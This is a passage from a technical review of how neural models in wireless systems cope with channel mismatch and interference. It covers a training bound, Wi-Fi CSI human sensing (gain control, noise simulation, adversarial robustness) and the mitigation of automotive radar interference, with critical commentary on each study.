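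The bound's penalty is even larger in the opposite direction, from a hard training channel to an easier one. For training at 0 dB and use at 10 dB, the divergence is 3.35 nats per feature and the channel term rises to about 10.4. Soltani and colleagues' neural receivers handled this direction better than the reverse, but the divergence measures only how different two channels are, not which is harder.

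#### Training with the bound as a penalty

A loose bound can still be a useful guide for training, because it identifies quantities that are worth keeping small. Each weight in He and colleagues' algorithm has a mean and a standard deviation. Training proceeds as follows:

1. Draw a channel from the artificial distribution.
2. Draw the weights at random, using their current means and standard deviations.
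3. Pass the training examples through the network and the channel, and compute the loss.
4. Add the two roots of the theorem, multiplied by 0.06. Estimate I and D_weights by averaging over several channel draws.
5. Change the means and standard deviations to reduce the sum.

D_channel stays constant during this process, so the designer has to reduce it beforehand by choosing a realistic artificial channel.

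The test used a toy problem called "two moons", in which 1,000 points on a plane form two interlocking crescents. A network with one hidden layer had to identify which crescent each point belonged to, and its 64 hidden features were sent over a simulated analog channel. The table gives the accuracy on test points.

| Channel in use | Standard training, no channel | Standard training, matched channel | New algorithm, matched channel |
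|---|---|---|---|
| Almost perfect | 93.35% | 92.85% | 93.50% |
| Strong noise | 69.25% | 89.95% | 91.35% |
| Severe fading | 75.95% | 88.50% | 90.05% |
| Both | 58.25% | 84.00% | 88.80% |

Most of the improvement comes from including the channel in training, which raised accuracy by almost 26 points in the worst case. The penalty added another 4.8 points in that case and about 1.5 with noise or fading alone. Those smaller gains would need repeated runs to confirm, and the paper does not report the spread of its results.

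He and colleagues also derived a second bound for networks trained without a simulated channel, where D_channel is infinite. This bound depends on how sensitive the loss is to changes in the channel layer. Training with this sensitivity as a penalty gave 86.15% in the worst case, better than standard training with the matched channel, but the result on the almost perfect channel fell by almost seven points. This method could suit an engineer who expects a bad channel but can't simulate it in training, although the penalty still uses the average size of the channel's distortion.

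The paper's figures also show how loose the bound is. With the new algorithm and a matched channel, the bound allowed the loss to rise by 3.3 to 3.6 from training to use, but the measured loss fell by 0.04 to 0.13. The loss was cross-entropy, which is 0.69 when a model gives each of two classes a probability of one half, so a network could do far worse than guessing and still satisfy the bound. He and colleagues call their bounds "relatively loose" and emphasize that they held in every test, but none of these values would help an engineer decide whether to deploy the network.

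### Requesting more data when uncertain

The methods so far treat every picture alike, whereas Zhao and colleagues resend data only when the server's answer is uncertain. Their system has two devices, one for colour pictures and one for depth images. Each runs its own feature network and transmits by joint coding. The server then judges the two sets of features separately.

For each device, a small network on the server produces an amount of evidence e for every class, which is zero or more. With C classes, the uncertainty is

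u = C / (C + sum of all e)

With ten classes and no evidence for any of them, u is 1. If one class has evidence of 30 and the others have none, u is 10 / 40, or 0.25. The belief in a class is its evidence divided by the same denominator, so the belief in that one class is 30 / 40, or 0.75. Beliefs and uncertainty always add up to 1.

A fixed formula combines the beliefs b₁ and b₂ from the two devices:

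b = (b₁ · u₂ + b₂ · u₁) / (u₁ + u₂ − u₁ · u₂)

Each device's belief is weighted by the other's uncertainty. Suppose the colour camera has an uncertainty of 0.9 because the room is dark, and the depth sensor has 0.2. The camera's beliefs then get a weight of 0.22 and the depth sensor's get 0.98. The camera has little influence on the result, provided its uncertainty is high when its picture is bad.

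Before combining the devices' data, the server compares each device's uncertainty with a threshold. If the uncertainty is higher, the server requests that device's features again and merges the new copy with the old one, up to three times. The threshold is set on the training data so that 20% of correctly classified examples exceed it. In the tests, the average retransmission rate was about 10%.

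All the systems were trained at 10 dB. The channel adds only noise in the first three rows, and both noise and Rayleigh fading in the last two.

| Channel in use | Joint-coding baseline | With evidence, no resending | With evidence and resending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0 dB | 54.43% | 57.03% | 57.35% |
| Noise, 10 dB | 57.02% | 57.78% | 57.90% |
| Noise, 20 dB | 57.49% | 57.95% | 58.07% |
| Fading, 0 dB | 48.86% | 49.52% | 50.27% |
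| Fading, 20 dB | 49.65% | 50.18% | 50.31% |

Resending the features raises accuracy by at most 0.75 points, with fading at 0 dB. The evidence step adds more, up to 2.6 points. Accuracy barely depends on the SNR in any column, so channel noise caused few of the errors and extra copies could correct few of them. Fading lowers accuracy by about eight points even at 20 dB, where there is little noise. This suggests model mismatch, which sending another copy of the features over the same kind of channel would not fix.

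The system helped much more when the sensors themselves were noisy. With Gaussian noise added to the depth images, the baseline's accuracy fell to about 17%, while the full system reached about 45%. The baseline joins the two sets of features into one list, so the bad depth features made its answers worse even though the colour picture was intact. With noise in the colour pictures, the baseline scored between 9% and 13% and the full system between 24% and 29%. The full system did slightly better as the noise grew stronger, possibly because a ruined picture is easier to recognize as useless than a mildly damaged one.

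Zhao and colleagues attribute this result to both the evidence step and the resending, but did not test them separately on noisy inputs. The evidence step probably accounts for nearly all of it. Resending gives the server another copy of features computed from the same noisy image, which averages out noise from the radio channel but leaves the sensor noise unchanged. The uncertainty value does not distinguish between the two kinds of noise, so the server may use its three requests on an image that resending cannot improve. A new exposure or an image from another camera would give it new information.

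## Human sensing with Wi-Fi signals

A Wi-Fi receiver estimates the channel for every packet so that it can decode the data. Sensing systems use the same estimates to infer where people are and what they are doing. They measure the changes in the channel that a neural receiver has to undo.

### How a moving body changes the channel

Wi-Fi uses OFDM, as 5G does, so the receiver gets one channel value for each subcarrier. Portner, Gringoli and colleagues (2026), in *Same Signal, Different Story*, write this value as a sum over all the paths that the signal takes:

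H_k = Σ α_p · exp(−j2π · f_k · τ_p)

Here α_p is the strength of path p, τ_p is its delay, and f_k is the frequency of subcarrier k. The exponential rotates the phase of each path according to its delay. A person in the room adds paths by reflecting some of the signal. When the person moves, the delays of those paths change, and the reflected waves move in and out of phase with the others.

If the direct path has a strength of 0.7 and the path via the person has a strength of 0.3, the total amplitude swings between 1.0 and 0.4. At 2.4 GHz the wavelength is 12.5 centimetres, so if the reflected path grows by one metre per second, the amplitude goes through eight full swings per second. Walking, clapping and falling each produce a different pattern of swings. A given delay on the reflected path also affects each subcarrier differently, so even a person standing still produces a pattern across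 the band that depends on their position.

The model receives a grid of amplitudes, with time on one axis and subcarriers on the other, and processes it much like an image. In Portner and colleagues' tests, a grid covers three seconds, with 700 time steps and 56 subcarriers, and the network scores each activity on its list. Many systems discard the phase. Eckhoff, Kang and colleagues (2026) explain in *UniCSI Towards a Universal Wi-Fi CSI Encoder for Ubiquitous Human Sensing* that clock and timing errors corrupt the phase and that the correction differs from chip to chip.

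These models become unreliable when the radio hardware distorts the signal, when packets are missing or arrive irregularly, or when the room, person or device was absent from the training data. These problems often overlap, since a new device also introduces its own distortions.

### The receiver's own errors

Before digitizing a signal, a receiver adjusts its amplification so that strong signals stay within the digitizer's range and weak ones remain measurable. This automatic gain control multiplies all the subcarriers of a packet by the same factor. A change of gain between packets can therefore look like movement.

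To isolate the effect of the receiver, Portner and colleagues sent the same signal through a splitter to eight receivers of six models. One participant performed seven activities in an office, and the empty room served as an eighth class. A network trained and tested on the same receiver was right about 95% of the time on several devices, and slightly less often on the cheapest ones, two ESP32 microcontrollers. A network trained on a software-defined radio without gain control scored below 60% on every other receiver. On one ESP32 it scored 20%, not far above the 12.5% expected from guessing.

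The remedy was to divide each packet's amplitudes by their average:

H_k (normalized) = H_k / mean(|H|)

After retraining on normalized data, the network scored above 82% for every pair of training and test devices, and above 95% for most. The signal had still contained the evidence, so most of the drop was due to model mismatch. Normalization removes each packet's overall strength, which can be useful, and accuracy fell slightly on the radio without gain control. Three other network designs had the same weakness and improved with the same fix.

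Gain control also harmed a method that uses no machine learning. Portner and colleagues simulated a reflection whose path grew by one metre per second and estimated its speed with a standard formula. On some receivers, the middle half of the estimates spanned as much as 0.6 metres per second. After normalization, the median estimate on every receiver was within 2 millimetres per second of the true value.

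### Why added noise is a poor simulation

Recording CSI under every possible disturbance is impractical, so researchers often take clean recordings and add Gaussian noise N:

H_k (simulated) = H_k (clean) + N_k

In *CSI Simulation*, Bouferroum, Alla and colleagues (2026) tested whether this formula's results resemble what real receivers report. The formula suits interference at the antenna, but CSI is computed after the signal has passed through several stages of the receiver. When interference raises the total power, gain control turns down the wanted signal too. The digitizer adds rounding errors and clips values outside its range. Filters then affect some subcarriers more than others.

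The formula can be far off. In a constructed example, the signal has a power of 100, interference adds 300, and an ideal gain control keeps the total at 100 by dividing both by four. The reported power then consists of 25 from the signal and 75 from interference. The standard method sets the noise power to the difference in reported power between disturbed and clean recordings. That difference is zero here, so the simulation adds no noise, although three quarters of the reported power is interference. Real gain control is less exact, but adding noise cannot reproduce a change that multiplies the signal, whatever the noise power.

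Bouferroum and colleagues used jamming as the disturbance because they could control its power. They recorded clean and jammed CSI on six ESP32 receivers, one in a quiet room and five in a busy laboratory. Their alternative to added noise, M_QTC, contains no explicit model of the circuits. It learns their combined effect from a clean and a jammed recording:

1. For each subcarrier, it replaces every clean amplitude with the jammed amplitude of the same rank. If 90% of clean values lie below 12 and 90% of jammed values lie below 9, then 12 becomes 9. This captures the compression by gain control, whatever its shape.
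2. It draws random scores that are correlated across subcarriers as in the jammed recording, because gain control moves the whole band together. A filter, s[n] = φ · s[n−1] + √(1−φ²) · z[n], makes the scores change gradually from packet to packet. Here z is the new random draw, and φ is the correlation between successive packets.
3. It rearranges the amplitudes from step 1 so that their order in time follows the scores. Rearranging leaves the distribution of values on each subcarrier unchanged.

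The table's first two columns give errors in the quiet room at the highest jamming power. The amplitude error is the average distance values would have to move to match the real distribution. The last column shows how well jamming detectors trained on each kind of data perform on real jamming at lower power in the laboratory. It is the probability that a detector ranks a random jammed example above a random clean one, so guessing gives 0.5.

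| Training data | Amplitude error | Error in correlation between subcarriers | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added Gaussian noise | 3.09 | 19.84 | 0.522 |
| Each subcarrier rescaled, plus correlated noise | 0.82 | 18.10 | 0.826 |
| The same, rearranged | 0.82 | 1.48 | 0.824 |
| M_QTC | 0.39 | 1.61 | 0.904 |
| Real jammed recordings | – | – | 0.967 |

With added noise, three of the five detector types did worse than guessing. Bouferroum and colleagues explain that this simulation exaggerates the shift in amplitude, so the detectors learned a decision boundary that was reversed on real data.

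They also state that M_QTC recovers 93% of the performance achieved with real data (0.904 divided by 0.967). Measured from the guessing level of 0.5, the share is 87%, and simple rescaling alone achieves 70%. Rearranging greatly improved the correlation between subcarriers but did not help detection, probably because the detectors used only each subcarrier's average amplitude.

M_QTC has to be trained on real jammed recordings, and detectors trained directly on real jamming did better. Its practical value therefore depends on whether it can turn one such recording into varied training data, which this comparison does not establish. It also has to be retrained for each position. On a receiver it had not been trained on, its combined error rose from at most 1.27 to 5.82, about as high as the worst result for added noise on any single receiver.

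Another problem for activity recognition is that step 3 orders the simulated amplitudes by random scores, so they no longer follow the movements in the clean recording. M_QTC also matched amplitude distributions better than four published methods on three public datasets, including changes of room and the presence of a person. But those tests did not measure whether a model trained on its output recognizes activities better.

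### What a Gaussian noise test leaves out

Adding noise to finished CSI mainly tests how a model copes with information loss. Gain control can cause model mismatch even when it leaves that information almost intact. A model could therefore pass a Gaussian noise test and still fail on a different brand of receiver. It could also fail the test because of values that no real receiver would report.

A more informative test would add interference before a simulated gain control, or replay disturbances recorded on the intended hardware. A simple first step is to multiply all subcarriers of a packet by one random factor and check whether the model's prediction changes. Engineers should compare the output of any simulation with at least one real recording. Bouferroum and colleagues expect added noise to remain a fair approximation for very weak interference, because it hardly changes the gain. The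 same caution applies to any sensor that adjusts itself to its input, because the adjustment alters the disturbance before it reaches the model.

### Sensing with ordinary traffic

Most Wi-Fi sensing systems send 100 to 1,000 extra packets per second to get regular measurements. According to *FuseFi* (Dong, Yang and Srivastava, 2025), this can cut the network's throughput by more than 40%. The paper's system instead uses the packets that the network already sends. These arrive in bursts and in different formats, at rates from ten to several thousand per second. Even during video streaming, about 70% of them carry no user data but help run the network, and each one still yields a channel estimate.

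FuseFi groups packets by format, normalizes the amplitude of each and drops any that arrive within 10 milliseconds of the previous one. A neural network then summarizes each four-second window at 64 reference times. For a reference time t, the summary is a weighted average over all packets p:

u(t) = Σ a_p(t) · v_p

Here v_p is the packet's CSI, and the weights a_p(t) sum to 1 and depend on the packet's content and arrival time. The output has the same size however many packets arrive, and the network doesn't need filler values for the gaps, such as the zeros that Itahara and colleagues used. Packets from the 2.4 GHz and 5 GHz bands enter the same average.

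In a controlled test, Dong and colleagues removed packets from a stream of 100 per second. They varied sparsity, the share of 10-millisecond slots without a packet, and burstiness, the standard deviation of the gaps between packets divided by their mean. With up to half of the slots empty, accuracy stayed between 84.9% and 86.8% at every level of burstiness from 0 to 3. With 90% of the slots empty but regular timing, accuracy was 85.2%. It fell to 73.7% only when 90% of the slots were empty and burstiness was 3.

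The test with real traffic took place in one office, where two phones streamed video while eight people each performed six activities. On each band, 56% to 60% of the slots were empty, and burstiness was about 1.7 to 1.8.

| Packets used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 5 GHz, data packets only | 91.4% |
| 5 GHz, all packets | 94.3% |
| 2.4 GHz, all packets | 86.1% |
| Both bands, all packets | 96.9% |
| Both bands, gaps filled by interpolation | 92.3% |
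| Both bands, extra packets at a fixed rate | 94.7% |

Interpolation, a common way to regularize such data, lowered accuracy by more than four percentage points. Without normalization, accuracy fell to 92.7%, which supports Portner and colleagues' finding about gain. The last row does not fairly compare ordinary and extra packets, because the extra ones used different radio channels and receivers.

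Sparsity mattered surprisingly little. With 90% of the slots empty, only ten packets per second remain, and if they are evenly spaced, a signal that oscillates eight times per second looks the same as one that oscillates twice. An accuracy of 85% suggests that the model relies partly on coarser features, such as how strongly the amplitude varies, or on peculiarities of individual recordings. Those peculiarities would help on the test set because the random split placed windows from the same two-minute recording in both the training and test data.

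FuseFi's network is small enough for an edge device. On a Raspberry Pi 5, a palm-sized computer, it processes each window in 8.7 milliseconds and uses 35 millijoules. These figures exclude grouping and normalizing the packets, which Dong and colleagues did separately in MATLAB.

### New people and new rooms

When Dong and colleagues trained FuseFi on data from seven people and tested it on the eighth, accuracy fell from 96.9% to 41.6%. Random guessing among the six activities would give 16.7%. Another model, CSI-BERT2, fell from 88.1% to 40.1% in a similar test on another dataset, so the weakness isn't specific to FuseFi.

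A short calibration recovered most of the loss. The researchers retrained only the network's last layer on labelled examples from the new person. Two minutes of examples raised accuracy to 91.3%, and four minutes raised it to 94.7%. However, each person performed each activity in a single recording, so the calibration examples came from the same recordings as the test examples. The results do not show whether the calibration would still work the next day, or after someone had moved a chair.

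All of FuseFi's own recordings come from one room. *Exposing the CSI* (2023) found that reliable generalization to unseen environments was still difficult after ten years of research. *The Universal Language of CSI* (2026) attributes part of the problem to most studies still relying on a single dataset recorded under fixed settings.

Several groups have therefore pooled public datasets to pretrain larger models. In *Scale What Counts, Mask What Matters* (2025), a pretrained model did 2.4 points better than one trained from scratch at identifying people by their gait, but 5.3 points worse at recognizing the activities of several people at once. Those tests used familiar rooms and people. The researchers also discarded every clip with more than 10% of its packets missing, so their data exclude the larger gaps that ordinary traffic produces.

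Pooling is awkward because devices report different numbers of subcarriers, from 14 to 2,048 in the 25 datasets that Eckhoff and colleagues collected. Earlier models stretch or pad each recording to a fixed grid. UniCSI instead labels each of K subcarriers, numbered from k = 0, with its relative position in the band:

position = (2k − K + 1) / K

A subcarrier's relative position is 0 at the centre of the band and close to −1 or 1 at the edges, for any number of subcarriers. Eckhoff and colleagues report that fixed-grid models fell towards chance on difficult tests with new conditions, while UniCSI still transferred. But relative position does not indicate the width of the band. An echo produces four times as many peaks and valleys across an 80 MHz channel as across a 20 MHz one, and the model has to infer this difference from the data.

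### Resistance to deliberate changes

An attacker may look for small changes to the CSI that cause a wrong answer. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, tested five kinds of model, from a simple multilayer network to a modern transformer. Two of their four datasets come from NTU-Fi, which was recorded in a laboratory, and the other two come from CSI-Bench. *A Survey on Wi-Fi Sensing Generalizability* (2025) describes the full CSI-Bench collection as 461 hours of recordings from commercial devices in 26 indoor environments.

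Without an attack, the models' macro F1 (the F1 score averaged across classes) ranged from 76.5% to 98.9% for recognizing activities and from 97.1% to 100% for identifying people. When the attack altered the signal by one hundredth of its power, attacks on activity recognition succeeded in 34.5% of cases on NTU-Fi and 47.7% on CSI-Bench, averaged over models and attack settings. At about a third of the signal's power, the success rates rose to 64.8% and 69.4%.

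Some attacks could change every value independently, which a real radio signal could not do. Others were limited to changes that vary smoothly over time and frequency and fit the relationship between antennas. The table compares the two types of attack, averaged over models and attack strengths, and gives the accuracy after adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked examples.

| Task and dataset | Attack success, unconstrained | Attack success, physically constrained | After adversarial training: no attack | After adversarial training: under attack |
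|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activity, NTU-Fi | 53.5% | 27.1% | 95.2% | 36.3% |
| Activity, CSI-Bench | 75.4% | 19.3% | 84.4% | 9.0% |
| Identity, NTU-Fi | 8.2% | 7.0% | 95.8% | 99.9% |
| Identity, CSI-Bench | 2.2% | 5.4% | 97.6% | 98.5% |

The constraints cut the attack success rate for activity recognition by half on NTU-Fi and by about three quarters on CSI-Bench, but had no consistent effect for identification. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes conclude that identification is inherently more resistant, but the attacker's goals differed between the two tasks. Any wrong answer counted as a success for activity recognition, whereas the identification model had to name a particular wrong person. This difference may also explain why identification accuracy appears higher under attack than without one.

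Adversarial training lowered accuracy on undisturbed activity data by roughly two to three points and required extra computation to search for damaging changes during training. Its benefit is harder to measure, because the adversarially trained models faced a more thorough attack than the original ones. Activity recognition clearly remained vulnerable, especially on the more realistic CSI-Bench data. On that data, randomized smoothing, which trains on noisy copies and takes a vote over noisy versions of each input, was more accurate under attack, at 22.5%, but its accuracy without an attack was only 77.8%.

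All of these attacks altered stored CSI, not radio signals. The physical constraints only approximate what a transmitter could achieve through a real channel and a receiver's gain control, so the success rates do not predict how often an over-the-air attack would work.

The simpler designs often resisted attacks better than the deeper ones. On NTU-Fi activities, attacks succeeded against the simple multilayer network 4.2% of the time and against the transformer 60.6%. The simple network was also the fastest, at an estimated 1.1 milliseconds per input on an edge device, compared with 446 milliseconds for a small convolutional network. But it needs 43 megabytes of memory, while the convolutional network needs 12. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes consider it practically necessary to store such a network's weights with fewer bits on embedded devices, and warn that this could reduce its accuracy and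 its resistance to attack.

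## Car radar disturbed by other cars' radar

A car radar transmits a signal and looks for the echoes, which lets the car measure distance and speed in darkness, rain and fog. Emergency braking and adaptive cruise control depend on these measurements. Most car radars share the frequencies between 76 and 81 GHz, and nothing coordinates their transmissions. Bazzi, Miccoli and colleagues (2026) write in *Analysis of Proactive Uncoordinated Techniques to Mitigate Interference in FMCW Automotive Radars* that mutual interference is not critical today, but that the industry expects it to become a problem as more cars carry more radars.

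### How a chirp measures distance and speed

Most car radars are frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radars. They transmit chirps, which are short signals whose frequency rises at a steady rate. By the time an echo returns, the transmitter has reached a higher frequency. The receiver mixes the echo with the outgoing signal, and the result oscillates at the difference between the two frequencies:

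f = slope × 2R / c

Here R is the distance to the object and c is the speed of light. *Automotive Radar Performance in Environments with Multiple Interference Sources* (Longman, Mardiks and colleagues at General Motors, 2026) describes a test radar, Radar A, with a slope of 26 MHz per microsecond. An echo from 60 metres away arrives after 0.4 microseconds, so its frequency differs by 10.4 MHz from the one being transmitted at that moment. A filter removes differences that are too large to come from a relevant distance, and a Fourier transform of each chirp's samples turns the remaining frequencies into distances.

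To measure speed, the radar compares successive chirps, which in Radar A start 27.4 microseconds apart. In that time, a car approaching at 20 metres per second moves 0.55 millimetres. This shortens the round trip by 1.1 millimetres, more than a quarter of the 3.9-millimetre wavelength, and so changes the phase of the echo. A second Fourier transform, across all 512 chirps, turns this steady phase change into a speed and produces a range-Doppler map, a grid with distance on one axis and speed on the other. The energy of an echo gathers in one cell of the map, while noise spreads over all of them. A detector, which can be a fixed rule or a neural network that processes the map like an image, then picks out the cells that contain objects.

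### What another radar adds

A radar echo travels out and back, so its power falls with the fourth power of distance, while a signal from another car's radar travels only one way and its power falls with the square of distance. If both radars have the same power and antennas, the other car's signal is stronger than the echo from that car by a factor of 4πR²/σ, where R is the distance between the cars and σ is the other car's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly it reflects. For a car 100 metres away with the cross-section of 10 square metres that Bazzi and colleagues assume, the factor is about 12,600, or 41 dB.

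The filter lets this signal through only while its frequency is close to the receiver's own. Suppose the filter passes differences within ±25 MHz, and the other radar has a slope of 10 MHz per microsecond instead of Radar A's 26. The difference between the two frequencies then changes by 16 MHz per microsecond and crosses the 50 MHz window in 3.1 microseconds, about a sixth of one of Radar A's chirps. This short burst contains every frequency in the window, so the Fourier transform spreads it over all distances and the noise floor rises.

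If the two slopes are equal, the difference stays constant and the transform turns it into a sharp peak, just as it does with an echo. The map then shows a false target, or ghost. A radar 30 metres away that starts its chirps at the same moment produces a ghost at 15 metres, because its signal makes only a one-way trip. With Radar A's settings, the other signal has to arrive within about 0.96 microseconds of the start of a chirp to produce a ghost at a plausible distance. For an identical radar with random timing, the chance of this is about 3.5%. The timing also has to stay the same from chirp to chirp. Ghosts are therefore rarer than a raised noise floor, but Bazzi and colleagues warn that manufacturers use a limited number of configurations, so radars with similar chirps are likely to encounter each other.

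Longman and colleagues tracked the disturbance through Radar A's processing while five other radars were on. In the raw samples, it affected only part of each chirp. After the first transform, it covered a range of distances, and after the second, it formed bands of noise across the speed axis.

The effect of interference on the output depended on the detector. Radar C reports every cell above a fixed threshold, so interference made it report many objects that did not exist. Radar B compares each cell with the average of its neighbours, so its threshold rose with the noise. It produced no such false alarms but lost its weaker detections. This second failure cannot be recognised from the map alone, because a map with few objects looks the same as a map of an empty road.

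Both of these detectors are conventional. A neural network given the same map could fail in either way, depending on its training. If it was trained only on maps without interference, it may have learned something close to a fixed threshold. Training on maps with interference could correct that, but wouldn't recover a target whose echo is too weak to distinguish from the raised noise.

### How much range interference costs

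To measure the effect, Longman and colleagues placed 30 small radars 7 metres from the radar under test, in a chamber whose walls absorb echoes. The table gives the measured change in signal quality. The remaining range is calculated from the radar equation, in which range varies with the fourth root of the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR).

| Active interferers | Radar A: rise in noise floor | Radar A: remaining range | Radar B: fall in SNR | Radar B: remaining range |
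|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.5 dB | 87% | 1 dB | 94% |
| 15 | 5 dB | 75% | 2.5 dB | 87% |
| 30 | 8 dB | 63% | 4 dB | 79% |

In an outdoor test, 15 interferers raised Radar A's noise floor by 6.5 dB, which corresponds to a 31% loss of range. A simulation of the same arrangement agreed with the measurements to within 1.5 dB.

Another outdoor test measured Radar B's range directly. A target at 180 metres became harder to detect with seven interferers and could not be detected after twelve. With all 30 switched on, the maximum range fell from 200 to 80 metres. The radar equation implies a loss of about 16 dB, four times the figure measured in the chamber. This is probably because ten of the outdoor interferers used chirps similar to Radar B's. The SNR fell most when these ten were switched on. The number of interferers alone therefore doesn't reliably predict how much the radar's performance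 will drop.

In these tests, the interfering radars were close to the victim radar and had a clear line of sight to it. To estimate what happens in traffic, Longman and colleagues simulated a six-lane highway with 49, 143 or 334 vehicles and up to seven radars per vehicle. Without countermeasures, the probability of detecting a target stayed above 95% in light traffic but fell below 20% in the worst cases, when a large share of vehicles had radar. Detection was worse at the middle density than at the highest because vehicles block each other's signals. Of the 143 vehicles, 33 had a clear line of sight to the victim, compared with 23 of the 334.

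This pattern depends on how the simulation treats vehicles. In Longman and colleagues' simulation, vehicles block signals and only the concrete walls reflect them. In Bazzi and colleagues' model, vehicles also reflect signals. Denser traffic then reduces the number of front radars that interfere directly but increases the total, and failures become more frequent overall. At 150 vehicles per kilometre, a front radar could have more than 20 potential interferers and almost never had fewer than two.

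### Cutting out the disturbed samples

The simplest repair is to find bursts in the raw samples that are much stronger than the rest of the chirp, set them to zero and continue with the Fourier transforms. This needs very little computation and works well against a short burst. If a sixth of the chirp is zeroed, as in the example above, the SNR of a target falls by only 0.8 dB.

The loss rises with the number of interfering radars. If six radars each disturb a random sixth of the chirp, only about a third of the samples remain and the loss is 4.8 dB. The gaps also spread the energy of strong targets into neighbouring cells. If the same sixth is missing from every chirp, the cell next to a truck contains a false signal only about 14 dB weaker than the truck's echo. A cyclist in that cell whose echo is 20 dB weaker than the truck's could go undetected.

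Oswald, Kulmer and Pernkopf (2025), in *On the Fractional Fourier Transform for FMCW Radar Interference Mitigation*, remove the interference with less damage to the echoes. An ordinary Fourier transform compresses a steady tone into a peak. The fractional version can instead compress a chirp of a particular slope. The method works as follows:

1. Compute the fractional transform at 256 settings, each of which suits a different slope.
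2. Find the highest peak and check whether it is at least 20 dB above its surroundings.
3. If it is, set the peak and a few dozen samples around it to zero.
4. Repeat until no peak passes the check.

An interfering chirp is concentrated in those few dozen samples, while an echo is spread over all 896. Zeroing the few dozen therefore removes at most about 5% of the echo's energy, however long the interference lasted in the original recording.

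The method needs roughly N²/2 multiplications for a chirp of N samples, or about 400,000 for 896 samples. An ordinary fast Fourier transform of that length needs on the order of 10,000. The N²/2 estimate applies if the interfering chirps don't cross one another in time and frequency, because the method can then remove them together. If they do cross, it has to remove them one at a time, and the number of multiplications grows with the number of interfering chirps.

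The method may fail to detect a chirp that covers only part of the receiver's band, because such a chirp does not compress properly. It also can't remove a ghost from another radar with the same slope, because the search excludes slopes close to the receiving radar's own, where real echoes would form peaks too. Oswald and colleagues tested the method on 250 synthetic range-Doppler maps and on a set of measured data.

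### Reconstructing the echoes with a learned model

A learned model can try to recover the echo from samples that the simple repair would discard. Stevens, Overdevest and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Generative Models for Bayesian Inference on High-Rate Sensor Data*, describe such a method, which treats the samples y of each chirp as a sum:

y = F·x + n + ε

Here x is a list of echo strengths at different distances, F converts that list into raw samples, n is the interference and ε is ordinary noise. The method has to find both x and n from their sum alone.

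It uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into realistic examples of its training data through many small steps. This one has trained on interference signals. For the echoes, the method relies on a simple assumption instead, that most distances contain no object. The reconstruction proceeds roughly as follows:

1. Start with random values for x and n.
2. Use the network to make n slightly more like the interference in its training data.
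3. Move every value in x towards zero by an amount λ, and set any value smaller than λ to zero.
4. Adjust x and n so that their sum fits the measured samples better.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 while gradually reducing the random noise.

The published example has one target, and interference covers a large part of the samples. The method recovers much of the signal and lowers the noise floor, but Stevens and colleagues report no detection rates.

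Computing time is a serious obstacle. A car radar has to complete each update, including measurement and all later processing, in 40 to 100 milliseconds. The method repairs each chirp separately for each receiving channel, so a high-resolution radar with 32 channels and 256 chirps needs 8,192 reconstructions per update. If these ran one after another, each would have to finish within 12 microseconds, even though it requires many passes through the network.

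Stevens and colleagues discuss several ways to save time, including starting from an estimate based on earlier frames instead of random noise. This made a similar method 25 times faster on ultrasound images of the heart. They suggest future research on applying the technique to raw sensor data.

### When a repair removes or invents a target

Every repair needs some difference between the echo and the interference. Zeroing works if they occupy different samples, and the fractional transform works if their frequencies change at different rates. Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decentralized No-Regret Frequency-Time Scheduling for FMCW Radar Interference Avoidance* that interference in dense traffic often overlaps with the echo in both time and frequency, which makes them fundamentally difficult to separate.

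If a radar measures a value of 5, all of it could come from interference, or 3 could come from interference and 2 from an echo. A model can only choose the combination that its training or assumptions make more likely. The information needed to distinguish them is lost, so the radar needs new evidence from a later frame or another sensor.

A learned repair may err in either direction. Step 3 of the reconstruction can remove weak targets. If λ is 0.2, an echo of strength 1.0 shrinks to 0.8, while one of 0.15 disappears. Step 4 can restore the weak echo if the samples clearly support it, but under strong interference they may not. Stevens and colleagues also warn that raw sensor signals vary enormously in strength, so networks trained on them can fit mainly the strong components at the expense of weak but important ones, which on a road may include the echo from a pedestrian.

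The same method could also produce false targets. If another car uses a kind of chirp that was absent from the training data, the network may miss some of the interference, and part of what it misses can end up in x. A ghost from a radar with the same slope is even harder to handle, because it forms one sharp peak at one distance, as the method assumes a real object does. The published example has a single target, so it does not show how often either error occurs.

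Common measures of signal quality can hide these errors. Oswald and colleagues, for example, compare methods partly by mean squared error, the average squared difference between the repaired signal and the true one. Suppose a scene contains a truck with an echo of strength 100 and a pedestrian with an echo of strength 1. A repair that gets the truck's echo wrong by 2% adds 4 to the total squared error. A repair that reproduces the truck's echo exactly but deletes the pedestrian's adds only 1, so it gets the better score.

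Even a lower noise floor can cause false alarms, because a detector like Radar B's sets its threshold from neighbouring cells. If the repair has emptied those cells, the threshold drops and small remnants of interference may be detected as objects. To test for this, engineers would have to place weak targets at known positions and count detections and false alarms before and after the repair, using the same detector as in the car. If that detector is a neural network, it should also be trained on repaired maps, because the repair changes what the background looks like.

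### Changing frequency or timing

If radars avoid interfering with each other, no lost signal has to be estimated. The simplest way to do this is to choose frequencies at random. Bazzi and colleagues modelled front radars whose chirps each occupy 150 MHz of a 3 GHz band. A frame consists of 2,000 chirps and takes half of each 25.6-millisecond cycle. They counted a frame as lost if at least 100 of its chirps (5%) collided with another radar's, and three lost frames in a row as a system failure.

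With ten potential interferers, the paper's formulas predict that about 41% of radars have a persistent overlap with at least one other if every radar keeps its initial frequency. Choosing a new frequency for each frame spreads the interference more evenly, but each radar then loses 38% of its frames and fails about every half second. If radars choose a new frequency for each chirp, one interferer hits an average of at most about 55 chirps per frame, well below the limit of 100, so the model predicts almost no failures.

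That last prediction is too optimistic for dense traffic. The formula applies the 100-collision limit to each interferer separately and does not add up collisions across interferers. Ten interferers would together hit about 260 of the 2,000 chirps, so a radar with a 5% limit would lose nearly every frame. Bazzi and colleagues call this limit conservative, and a radar that tolerated 20% damaged chirps would still work. Choosing a new frequency for each chirp may therefore work, but only if the radar's processing tolerates frequent small losses.

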